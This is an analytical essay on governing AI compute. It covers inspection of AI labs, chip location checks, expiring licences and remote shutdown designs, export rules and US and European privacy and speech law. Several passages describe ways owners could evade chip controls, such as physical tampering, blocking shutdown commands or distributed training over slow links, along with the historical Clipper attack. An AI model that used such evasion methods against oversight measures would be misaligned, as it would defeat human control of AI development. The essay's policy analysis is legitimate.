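In an AI Frontiers article, Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose letting inspectors see almost everything in a few companies rather than waiting for better proofs. They call this "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. They could also question employees and visit data centres. AI agents would help them search the records.

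These inspectors could enforce rules that an authority could not enforce by counting operations alone. For example, if governments banned AI systems from carrying out AI research on their own, inspectors could find out what the jobs using the most compute were for. They could also check which skills a developer was adding to a model after its main training run. But they would not find a secret cluster elsewhere. To find one, Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at known sites, and using satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

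The two researchers are not very worried about trade secrets, because they think rival states can already steal them fairly easily. That argument doesn't address employees' privacy. According to their article, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and the inspectors would get access to internal logs. An engineer's messages may mention an illness, a complaint about a manager or a conversation with a journalist. Employees would be watched much more closely than the foreign customers in the Commerce Department's proposal, and some of the observers would work for a foreign government.

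However, whole-lab inspection would affect far fewer people, all of whom would have chosen to work in an industry that many of its own members consider dangerous. The effect on privacy would depend heavily on whether inspectors could read all messages or only records of training runs, and on whether anyone could use what they found for other purposes, such as identifying a whistleblower.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised a milder form of inspection, by outside evaluators embedded in each company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match it. Independent evaluators could examine a company's work without passing its secrets to a rival state, which would avoid much of the difficulty Daley describes. But the commitments are voluntary, and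 a company could restrict its evaluators' access just when they found something serious. A law could guarantee that access while limiting what evaluators may pass on to the government.

AI companies also hold their users' conversations with their models. An auditor can check whether a cluster is training a model or answering questions by measuring its traffic without reading any of it, so a law about training could put those conversations off limits. A law against particular uses of AI could not do that, because enforcing it would require looking at what people had asked.

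## Chips that can be located, limited or switched off remotely

An authority that can observe a data centre but not control it needs other people to act on what it finds. It can order the owner to stop a training run, and the owner can obey, refuse or go to court. If the owner refuses, officials need police to enter the building or an electricity company to cut the power, and either can ask to see a court order. If officials can switch off the chips remotely, they need nobody's help, and although the owner can still sue, the cluster will already have stopped.

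Supporters of remote controls want to be able to act quickly because a dangerous training run might finish before a legal dispute over it is settled. Under the test of command, however, a power to stop computers is much more serious than a power to count or locate them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty controls by how close they are to use. "Near-term" controls need engineering but no basic research, while controls that require R&D have no working prototype. The table shows the ratings most relevant to controlling chips remotely.

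| Control | What an authority can do with it | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Observe | Currently deployable |
| Location check by signal delay | Observe | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Operation counter inside the chip | Observe, or stop the chip at a set total | Requires R&D |
| Limit on links between chips | Restrict the size of clusters | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |
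| Licence that expires unless renewed | Stop the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote shutdown | Stop the chip | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Stop the run | Speculative |

### How the controls work

A location check times a chip's reply to a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal and the chip answers with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so

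distance ≤ ½ × speed of light × round-trip time

The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km away, since the signal must travel both ways. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. A late reply proves little, because a busy network can also cause one. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough for these checks and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

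An expiring licence lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of computing. To renew the licence, the chip generates a random number, and the authority signs a new licence containing that number, so that nobody can reuse an old one. The chip then checks the signature. In a design by the researcher Petrie, thousands of small circuits do this checking, and each can disable an essential part of the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100 chip's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small could also resist physical attacks. A milder scheme described by the research organisation RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed.

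An expired licence stops a chip without a remote command, so the owner cannot keep it running by disconnecting it from the internet. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a thirty-day licence would let it finish, while a three-day licence, unless renewed, would stop it about a tenth of the way through. But with three-day licences, every data centre in the country could shut down if the licensing office closed for a long weekend.

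A chip can be shut down remotely by withholding its licence or sending it a command. In a variant called region locking, the chip stops working if it cannot confirm its location, so a network fault could disable a legal machine.

One proposal would fix chips in groups and keep traffic between each group and other chips below one gigabyte per second, whereas an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours. A group could still run a finished model, but training a very large one across many groups would be slow. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but if the methods keep improving, the limit will become less effective.

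Owners can also attack the chips physically. Ansari expects companies to look mostly for software flaws, while well-funded criminals could extract secrets by measuring a chip's power consumption. A state could edit the circuits themselves, but it could hardly do so on thousands of chips one by one. It could do much more damage by adding a back door, a concealed way into the system, to a whole production run at the factory. Since nobody can promise a chip that resists every attack, Ansari's standard is one that shows evidence of tampering, like a seal on a nuclear store.

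Leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that can securely count their own operations, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and the chips would take another four years to spread widely. That adds up to at least five and a half years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would come within reach of one gaming card within that time. The controls could easily arrive too late for the capabilities that people most want to contain.

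### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks or inventories for exported AI chips, but not shutdown switches. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), that May. It would have given the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department would also have had to study ways to change how smuggled chips function, and to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate. That could have led to a remote shutdown switch without another vote in Congress.

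By June 2026 the proposal was milder. U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exports. Location checks, on-site audits and regular confirmations from a trusted American company would all qualify. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States or to exports not meant for AI data centres, so they would not affect home computers.

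The amendment also says that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, which disables a chip, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This is weaker than a ban, because the department could still require "enhanced" mechanisms later, and an official who wanted a switch might argue that Congress had only declined to order one. The amendment also adopts a section of existing export law that exempts decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies. The proposal therefore does well on reach but rather badly on legal restraint.

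Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, which would also include two measures on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would fight smuggling without requiring changes to the chips. It would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines from cases they helped to bring, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

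### Nvidia, China and alleged back doors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were already possible. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied the allegation.

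A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a switch built into a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. Nvidia had a commercial reason to take this position, since foreign customers might avoid chips that Washington could turn off, but that does not make the security argument wrong.

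The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the argument to location checks, where it is less convincing. Hacking a remote off switch lets an attacker shut down a data centre, whereas hacking a location check may reveal where the data centre is, which is seldom a secret outside the military.

A manufacturer also can't easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no back door. Some designers of chip controls recommend open-source circuits so that outsiders can examine them. A buyer would still have to trust that the factory built the published design and added nothing else.

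Eastland notes that an industry group to which Nvidia belonged called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since developed its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company introduced the software in December 2025, mainly to help customers manage their data centres. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced compulsory location checks, using this software, for overseas "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

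TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the customer's servers that sends readings to Nvidia but cannot change anything, so nobody can use it to switch chips off. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not one warehouse from the next. Nvidia could presumably still refuse, without a court's approval, to sell new chips to a company that declined to install the program.

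### The Clipper chip

Reber cited the Clipper chip as a warning. In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed using this chip, which the National Security Agency had designed, to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split into two parts that were useless on their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would hold one part, and an office of the Treasury would hold the other. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts and listen to the calls.

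Each call began with a 128-bit block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that call in encrypted form. The receiving chip refused to work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. Each block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and finding one took about 42 minutes on average on his equipment. The receiving chip would then work, but the police could not use the false block to recover the key. The search was too slow for most telephone calls but might have worked for e-mail.

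The flaw was embarrassing, but the scheme was voluntary, and Clipper failed mostly because few people wanted it. The encryption method was secret, so independent experts could not examine it properly. Foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones that the American government could tap, and free software such as PGP encrypted messages without giving anyone a spare key. By 1996 the administration had moved on to other plans for storing keys.

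Clipper is good evidence that secret designs hide mistakes and that customers avoid products they distrust. It is weaker evidence about whether controls on AI chips would work, because developers have few alternatives to the leading AI chips and a government can make controls compulsory. Clipper was also built to let officials listen to private conversations, while an expiring licence can stop a chip without revealing anything about what it computes. But a shutdown key is more dangerous in one respect, because a thief could use it to harm everyone who had installed the approved chips, whereas Blaze's attack only let users escape surveillance.

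### One key, several keys or no key

Suppose all of a country's large clusters use chips with a built-in control, and then a hostile government comes to power. If that government holds the only key, it needs nobody's consent to shut down a rival's company, an opposition newspaper's cloud provider or data centres in another country.

The damage a thief could do with the same key depends on the design. A stolen key for shutdown commands could turn off every chip that received them, including those in banks and hospitals, while a stolen key for issuing licences could only keep forbidden chips running. But an attacker could shut down all the chips that need its licences by knocking the licensing office offline for long enough, without stealing a key. In Petrie's design, the matching public key is a permanent part of the chip, so the authority could not replace a stolen key without replacing the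 chips.

A split key makes both abuse and theft harder, but the details matter a great deal. If *k* out of *n* keyholders must sign each licence, a thief needs *k* keys to forge one, while *n* − *k* + 1 holders can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With five keyholders:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
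| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Requiring all five keyholders to sign each licence gives the best protection against forgery, but it lets one hostile government shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. If the keyholders instead sign shutdown commands, and each command needs four of the five signatures, the chips keep working until four holders agree to stop them. This is much safer for liberty, though an owner could evade a shutdown by blocking the command.

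The keyholders also have to be more independent than Clipper's two agencies were, because five allied governments could easily agree to cut off a sixth. Ansari describes proposals that require approval from all or most of a group of governments, but found no detailed design. For example, nobody has settled what a chip should do when a keyholder fails to reply.

A fixed rule, such as a permanent limit on fast links, has no key to steal. A hostile government could not tighten it on chips already in use or apply it only to opponents. It could order stricter chips in future, but these would take years to replace the old ones. But nobody could correct a mistake in the rule or let a university exceed the limit for a climate simulation. If training over slow connections became good enough, the rule would still hinder the university without stopping a dangerous training run.

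A switch controlled by one government fails the test of division of power, and even good courts would be a weak safeguard because the shutdown comes before the hearing. A shared switch is easier to defend, provided that independent parties hold the keys and the chips keep running when those parties disagree. A democratic government can manage without either kind of switch for clusters on its own territory, since it can send police with a court order or have the power cut. A remote switch mainly lets it act faster, with fewer witnesses, or in another country. As Ansari points out, the IAEA cannot disable a nuclear plant remotely, and countries that import chips will probably not want to give the United States that power over their data centres.

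## Legal limits on searches, licences and compelled code

A remote switch can stop a cluster before a judge has heard the case, but reports, inspections and licences usually leave time to go to court. People's protection then depends on what the court requires of the government. Human-rights law has one general test for measures that intrude on privacy, while American courts apply separate rules to searches, licences and compelled speech. A compute law might have to satisfy all of those rules.

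### A report and a search under human-rights law

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, lets a government interfere with private life only under certain conditions, which lawyers usually group into four. The first, legality, requires a published law clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it. The government must also have a legitimate aim, such as public safety. The measure must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work about as well, and proportionate, meaning that its benefit justifies the harm to the people it affects.

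A law requiring developers to report the size, date and place of any training run above 10^26 FLOP would very likely survive a legal challenge. The threshold is clear, and public safety is a legitimate aim. Voluntary reporting would be less intrusive, but a developer with something to hide would not report. The reports would contain almost nothing about private individuals, and the duty would cover perhaps a dozen companies, which have weaker privacy claims than people at home. The law would be more doubtful if the regulator could change the threshold overnight, because nobody could then foresee who had to report.

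A law might instead require cloud companies to search their customers' files for models that could help someone attack a computer network, without explaining how to recognise such a model. Its aim would be just as legitimate, but it may not meet the legality requirement because it is so unclear. It would probably fail on necessity too, because companies can use billing records to rule out nearly every customer without opening a file. It would also expose the data of hospitals, law firms and everyone else who rents a server, just to find a handful of developers. A narrower duty might meet these requirements, such as one that let a judge order the inspection of a single customer's files after usage records had revealed a large undeclared job.

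The European Court of Human Rights decided a similar case, *Podchasov v. Russia*, in February 2024. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of a few users it suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram said it could not do this without weakening encryption for everybody. The court held that a duty to decrypt messages that only the sender and recipient can read was disproportionate, because it would affect all other users.

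### When a cloud company becomes a government agent

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and the police normally need a warrant from a judge. The amendment does not restrict private companies, so a cloud company can look through a customer's files for its own reasons without violating it. A search the company carries out on the government's behalf may violate the amendment.

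Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, compares compute rules with the law on child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google had compared a user's files with digital fingerprints of known images and reported a match. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google was not a government agent, because the law required it to report such images but did not require it to scan for them.

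Courts disagree about the exact test for when a company's search makes it an agent of the government. Several ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or itself. In the Sixth Circuit, a company can be an agent if it performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government. Companies have fairly easily shown that they had their own motives. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had "an independent business purpose" for scanning.

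Lu concludes that the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal would not have made cloud companies into government agents, since they would have had to report only the training runs they knew about. This may be a little generous, because the proposal treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a cautious company might have started looking for such runs to be safe. A law that required companies to examine training data would be much more likely to make them government agents. As far as the public knows, the leading cloud companies don't inspect the models their customers train, so if they began after such a law passed, they could hardly claim to be doing it for their own reasons. As government agents, they would normally need a warrant, as the police do.

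Even when a company searches voluntarily, officials may look only at what the company has already seen. Two federal appeals courts have held that investigators went too far when they opened material that no employee had examined, while two others have let investigators rely on a software match. The difference would matter for computing jobs because software often misclassifies them. In the earlier example, it flagged 499 innocent jobs while catching 19 reportable ones. If a flag alone let officials open a customer's data, most of the customers they searched would have had nothing to report. An employee could check each flag first, but a company resembles a government agent more closely as it does more checking to satisfy the law.

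### What customers hand over to the cloud

Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a business cannot rely on the Fourth Amendment to keep it from the government. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Lu expects courts to treat payment details, usage logs and the amount of computing a customer buys the same way, because cloud companies need these records to run their business. The government could therefore probably require cloud companies to report usage figures without a warrant. The contents of a customer's files are much better protected, just as a telephone conversation is better protected than the number dialled.

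The Supreme Court has been narrowing the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from his phone companies. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, after Lu's article. Google had given police about two hours of location data on a man who had been near a robbed credit union. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that six of the nine justices agreed with him that this was a search, even though he had switched on the location feature himself. According to the post, the ruling casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information.

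A bill for 20,000 chips reveals far less about anyone's life than a map of their movements, so Lu's conclusion about usage figures probably still holds. It is weaker for rules that cover ordinary individuals, because a log of the times and IP addresses a student used to manage a rented server is also a rough record of where the student was. The 2024 proposal would have collected such logs only from foreign customers, who have fewer constitutional rights, and extending the rule to Americans would be harder to defend.

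Congress has also limited what cloud companies may disclose, through the Stored Communications Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the government needs anything from a subpoena to a warrant under the Act, depending on the type of data. A new compute law would have to fit these rules or amend them.

Regulators looking for an undeclared training run may not know whose records to request. Police with the same problem sometimes use "reverse warrants", which order a company to search its records for anyone who matches a description. In September 2025, federal investigators obtained one that required OpenAI to identify a user who had asked ChatGPT about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2024 that a reverse warrant for location data was a "general" warrant, a kind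 that is forbidden because it gives officials too much freedom to search. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Chatrie*. A law that requires every computing job above a fixed size to be reported largely avoids the problem, because officials don't have to search everybody's data to find a few developers.

### Does encryption create a right to privacy?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys. They also offer confidential computing, which hides data from the cloud company even while its machines are processing it. Lu argues that customers who use these services have a reasonable expectation of privacy, like someone who locks a briefcase.

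Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language. If the police lawfully obtain a letter in a language they don't understand, they may have it translated without a warrant. Courts had also allowed investigators to piece together shredded papers from a suspect's rubbish. Kerr's critics reply that anyone can learn a language but hardly anyone can guess an encryption key, and that the suspect had thrown the shredded papers away.

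This dispute has limited bearing on cloud computing, because Kerr's argument is about reading data that the government has already obtained lawfully. Forcing a cloud company to hand over a customer's files may be a search whether or not the files are encrypted.

Kerr argues that accepting a company's terms of service should not count as consent to a search. Some courts have held that it can, especially if the terms clearly say that the company inspects files or helps the police. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit doubted that such terms would usually remove a customer's rights. If the view that accepting the terms counts as consent prevailed, a government could press every cloud company to add a monitoring clause to its contracts, and then say that the customers had agreed.

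### Inspections without a warrant

American businesses, including chemical plants, can usually demand a warrant before an inspection. The Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law that allowed inspections during business hours. The owner, Joseph Burger, had neither the required licence nor a record of his stock, and the officers found stolen cars. The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for inspecting such businesses without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must replace the warrant with clear limits on when, where and what officials inspect.

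*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow this exception is. The city required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the power to inspect on demand because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It also said that nothing about running a hotel posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

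Data centres don't fit the exception well today, because they have no long history of special inspections and most of their work is harmless. Congress could strengthen the case by licensing only the largest training clusters and setting out the dangers in the law. Gun dealers are a plausible model, because they know when they take out a licence that they will be inspected. But a court would still have to accept that training a frontier model is clearly dangerous, which many experts dispute.

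A cloud company's customer records look much like a hotel register, so *Patel* suggests that the government may require companies to keep these records but must let companies challenge a demand to see them. Customers' files are more like the guests' rooms. In 1964, the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not authorise the police to search a guest's room, and a data centre's owner should not be able to authorise a search of a tenant's data either.

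A hearing would delay the regulator only briefly. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month even on 100,000 chips, so a court could rule within days and leave plenty of time to stop it. Police can already enter without a warrant in a real emergency. A regime for large training runs therefore doesn't need the junkyard exception, and a legislature would be wise not to depend on it.

### Compelled reports and compelled code

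The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, so companies sometimes challenge reporting duties as compelled speech. Courts are lenient when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the information must be factual and uncontroversial, and providing it must not be unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a customer's name or the size and date of a training run would meet this standard.

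The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to report models that someone could use in cyberattacks, but it left unclear who would judge this or how. Lu argues that a company forced to make this judgement might be expressing an opinion, in which case a court could apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it seldom manages to do. A FLOP threshold is a crude measure of danger, but it requires companies to count operations instead of guessing what a model might do.

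If a customer's data is encrypted, a cloud company may be unable to inspect it without writing new software to get round its own protection. Apple objected in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to write such software to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before the court could settle the matter (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024).

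Lu argues that forcing cloud companies to write decryption tools is probably compelled speech. Appeals courts have recognised that programmers use code to express ideas. Cloud companies have also publicly promised not to read their customers' data, and making them write a back door would force them to contradict that promise. A back door to every account would also be far too broad to survive strict scrutiny, since very few customers train dangerous models, and those few could add their own encryption.

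This argument is weaker than the one about searches. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only makes a machine work, and some scholars put encryption software in the second group. Since 1994, federal law has also required American telephone companies to design their networks so that police can wiretap them, and no court has struck down that requirement as compelled speech. But if Lu is right, the argument could extend to chip controls. Nvidia has publicly promised that its chips have no back doors or kill switches, so it could object that an order to write a shutdown program compels speech.

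Bernabei and colleagues recommend that controls on chips collect only a few facts, such as whether a run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. They would also accept snapshots of a model's weights, but a stolen snapshot would be worth far more than a stolen yes-or-no answer.

### What a licence has to include

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines which restrictions on AI would survive in an American court. It considers requiring government approval to train or release models, and requiring secrecy for dangerous AI research. Mark and Scher favour restrictions, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Barnett does.

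Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. It probably doesn't protect the weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads as an argument. It doesn't cover hardware. No Supreme Court decision settles these points. They also expect courts to protect the text people produce with a model as the users' own speech, so a rule about what models may write would meet more resistance than a rule about chips.

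A licensing scheme can be a "prior restraint", meaning that officials decide in advance whether someone may speak. Such a scheme needs four safeguards, which come largely from old cases about film censors and parade permits:

- The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
- The agency decides promptly.
- The applicant can go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

These safeguards are unnecessary if the rule regulates only the time, place or manner of speech and not its content. There is a good argument that a licence requirement for any training run above 10^26 FLOP is content-neutral, because it depends on the number of operations. Refusing to let a company release a model because the model can explain how to make a pathogen is more likely to count as regulating content, which would trigger strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In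 *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

The Constitution also limits how officials may withdraw a licence. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him before a hearing but required it to hold one promptly afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would raise the same issue on a much larger scale, because even a short suspension could cost a developer a great deal of money.

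Mandatory secrecy for research would reach furthest into people's lives, and it would also be much the hardest control to defend under American law. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A concurring opinion said that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" for a court to block it, and Mark and Scher treat this as the standard. When the government won its temporary order against *The Progressive*, it had evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. It has no comparable evidence about AI, and Mark and Scher concede that it may not have any before a court has to rule.

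### Who has to approve the rules

According to Mark and Scher, no existing agency has the authority to run either scheme. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old clean-air law to move the country's electricity supply away from coal. A president who tried to license AI training by reinterpreting an old emergency statute would probably lose for the same reason. The doctrine is a valuable safeguard for opponents of compute governance, because a narrow reporting law could not easily become a licensing system without another vote in Congress.

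Mark and Scher are more worried about delay. A major federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in final review, on top of the time it takes to write. These stages can total 240 days, in which time the compute needed for a given capability would halve if methods became three times as efficient each year. Agencies also need approval for the forms they send to companies, and getting it can take 208 days before the last stage of review. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from many of these requirements.

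Letting the regulator change rules without public comment would make it faster but weaken the legal restraints on it. Public comment gives small companies and universities a chance to object before a rule applies to them, and the agency has to respond. A legislature could allow quick changes that loosen a threshold or last only a few months, and keep the full procedure for permanent rules that cover more people.

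### Montana's right to compute

Some opponents of compute rules want laws that specifically protect computing. Montana's governor signed the first such American law on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases this protection on the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. Any government restriction on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

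The definition of computational resources covers almost anything that stores or processes information, digital or analog. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order", and the state must have no less restrictive way to protect the public. The act gives four examples of such interests: risk plans for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centres, which might include noise. The list doesn't include preventing a catastrophe, but it is open-ended, and the preamble mentions concern in the industry that some uses of powerful computers may endanger public health and safety.

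A Montana rule requiring reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP would probably be lawful. It might not even count as a restriction, since the developer could go ahead with the run after filing the report. A licence requirement clearly would be a restriction, because the act covers permits and conditions that restrict the normal use of a computer. Confining the requirement to the largest clusters would help the state show that it was narrowly tailored. The state would also need evidence of the danger and a reason why reports and audits were not enough. A ban would need stronger evidence, and a rule covering home computers would almost certainly fail.

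The Montana act is weaker than its language suggests, and for now it mainly restrains cities, counties and state agencies. It binds only state and local government, so Congress could still license or ban large clusters in Montana. It protects only "lawful purposes", and a future legislature might argue that training without a licence was no longer lawful. The legislature could also repeal the act, since it is an ordinary statute, though the right would survive if a court agreed that the state constitution already contained it.

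Other states have been slow to follow. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill in March 2026, but it went to further study after a Senate vote in May and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). ALEC Action, a conservative advocacy group, had said in its appeal *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that the state would be the second to adopt such a law. Ohio's bill had not got past a House committee by March, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, urged Ohio to copy Montana's definition of a compelling interest. Without a definition, judges would have to decide for themselves how much danger justifies a restriction.

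## Who holds the power to grant or refuse computing capacity

A licensing law could satisfy the courts and exempt every home computer, yet still let one office decide which companies may build advanced AI. The office might come to protect the large companies it regulates from new competitors. A president might use it to help friends and punish critics. A country that controls the supply of chips could keep other countries dependent on it. In the worst case, a small group could use the office to deny advanced AI to everyone else and then seize power.

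US export-control law already lets the Department of Commerce decide which buyers abroad may receive advanced chips. In June 2026, an order under the same law led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everyone.

### Rationing chips by country

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips and some model weights. It divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Germany and Japan, could buy chips with few limits. Most other countries received an allocation, and according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials would normally approve sales until it was used up and refuse them afterwards. They would normally refuse all sales to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia.

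The standard allocation was about 50,000 H100 chips for the three years to 2027, half the number in the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards it, so the rule hardly affected universities and small companies and did fairly well on reach. Its main weakness was that one government ranked all the others without their agreement, whereas countries without nuclear weapons had at least agreed to the NPT's restrictions by signing it. The ranking put Poland and Portugal in the middle tier and Germany in the top one, although all three belong to the European Union's single market.

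The United States could refuse other countries computing capacity because nearly all advanced chips depend on American designs or equipment. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would use a similar dependence to make countries supervise their AI developers, but a government can also use such dependence to get better terms of trade.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before companies would have had to start complying, according to the risk-intelligence company Kharon. But the law firm Willkie (2026) reported the following January that the department had published neither a formal repeal nor a replacement. The text was still in the regulations, so companies had little assurance that officials wouldn't later decide to enforce it.

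That same month, the department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. In return, the US government would receive 25% of the revenue, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country still need licences for their subsidiaries elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

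In a year, the United States went from planning a quota on chips for Poland to allowing chip sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds, and nobody in Poland or China had a vote on the change.

### The order to Anthropic

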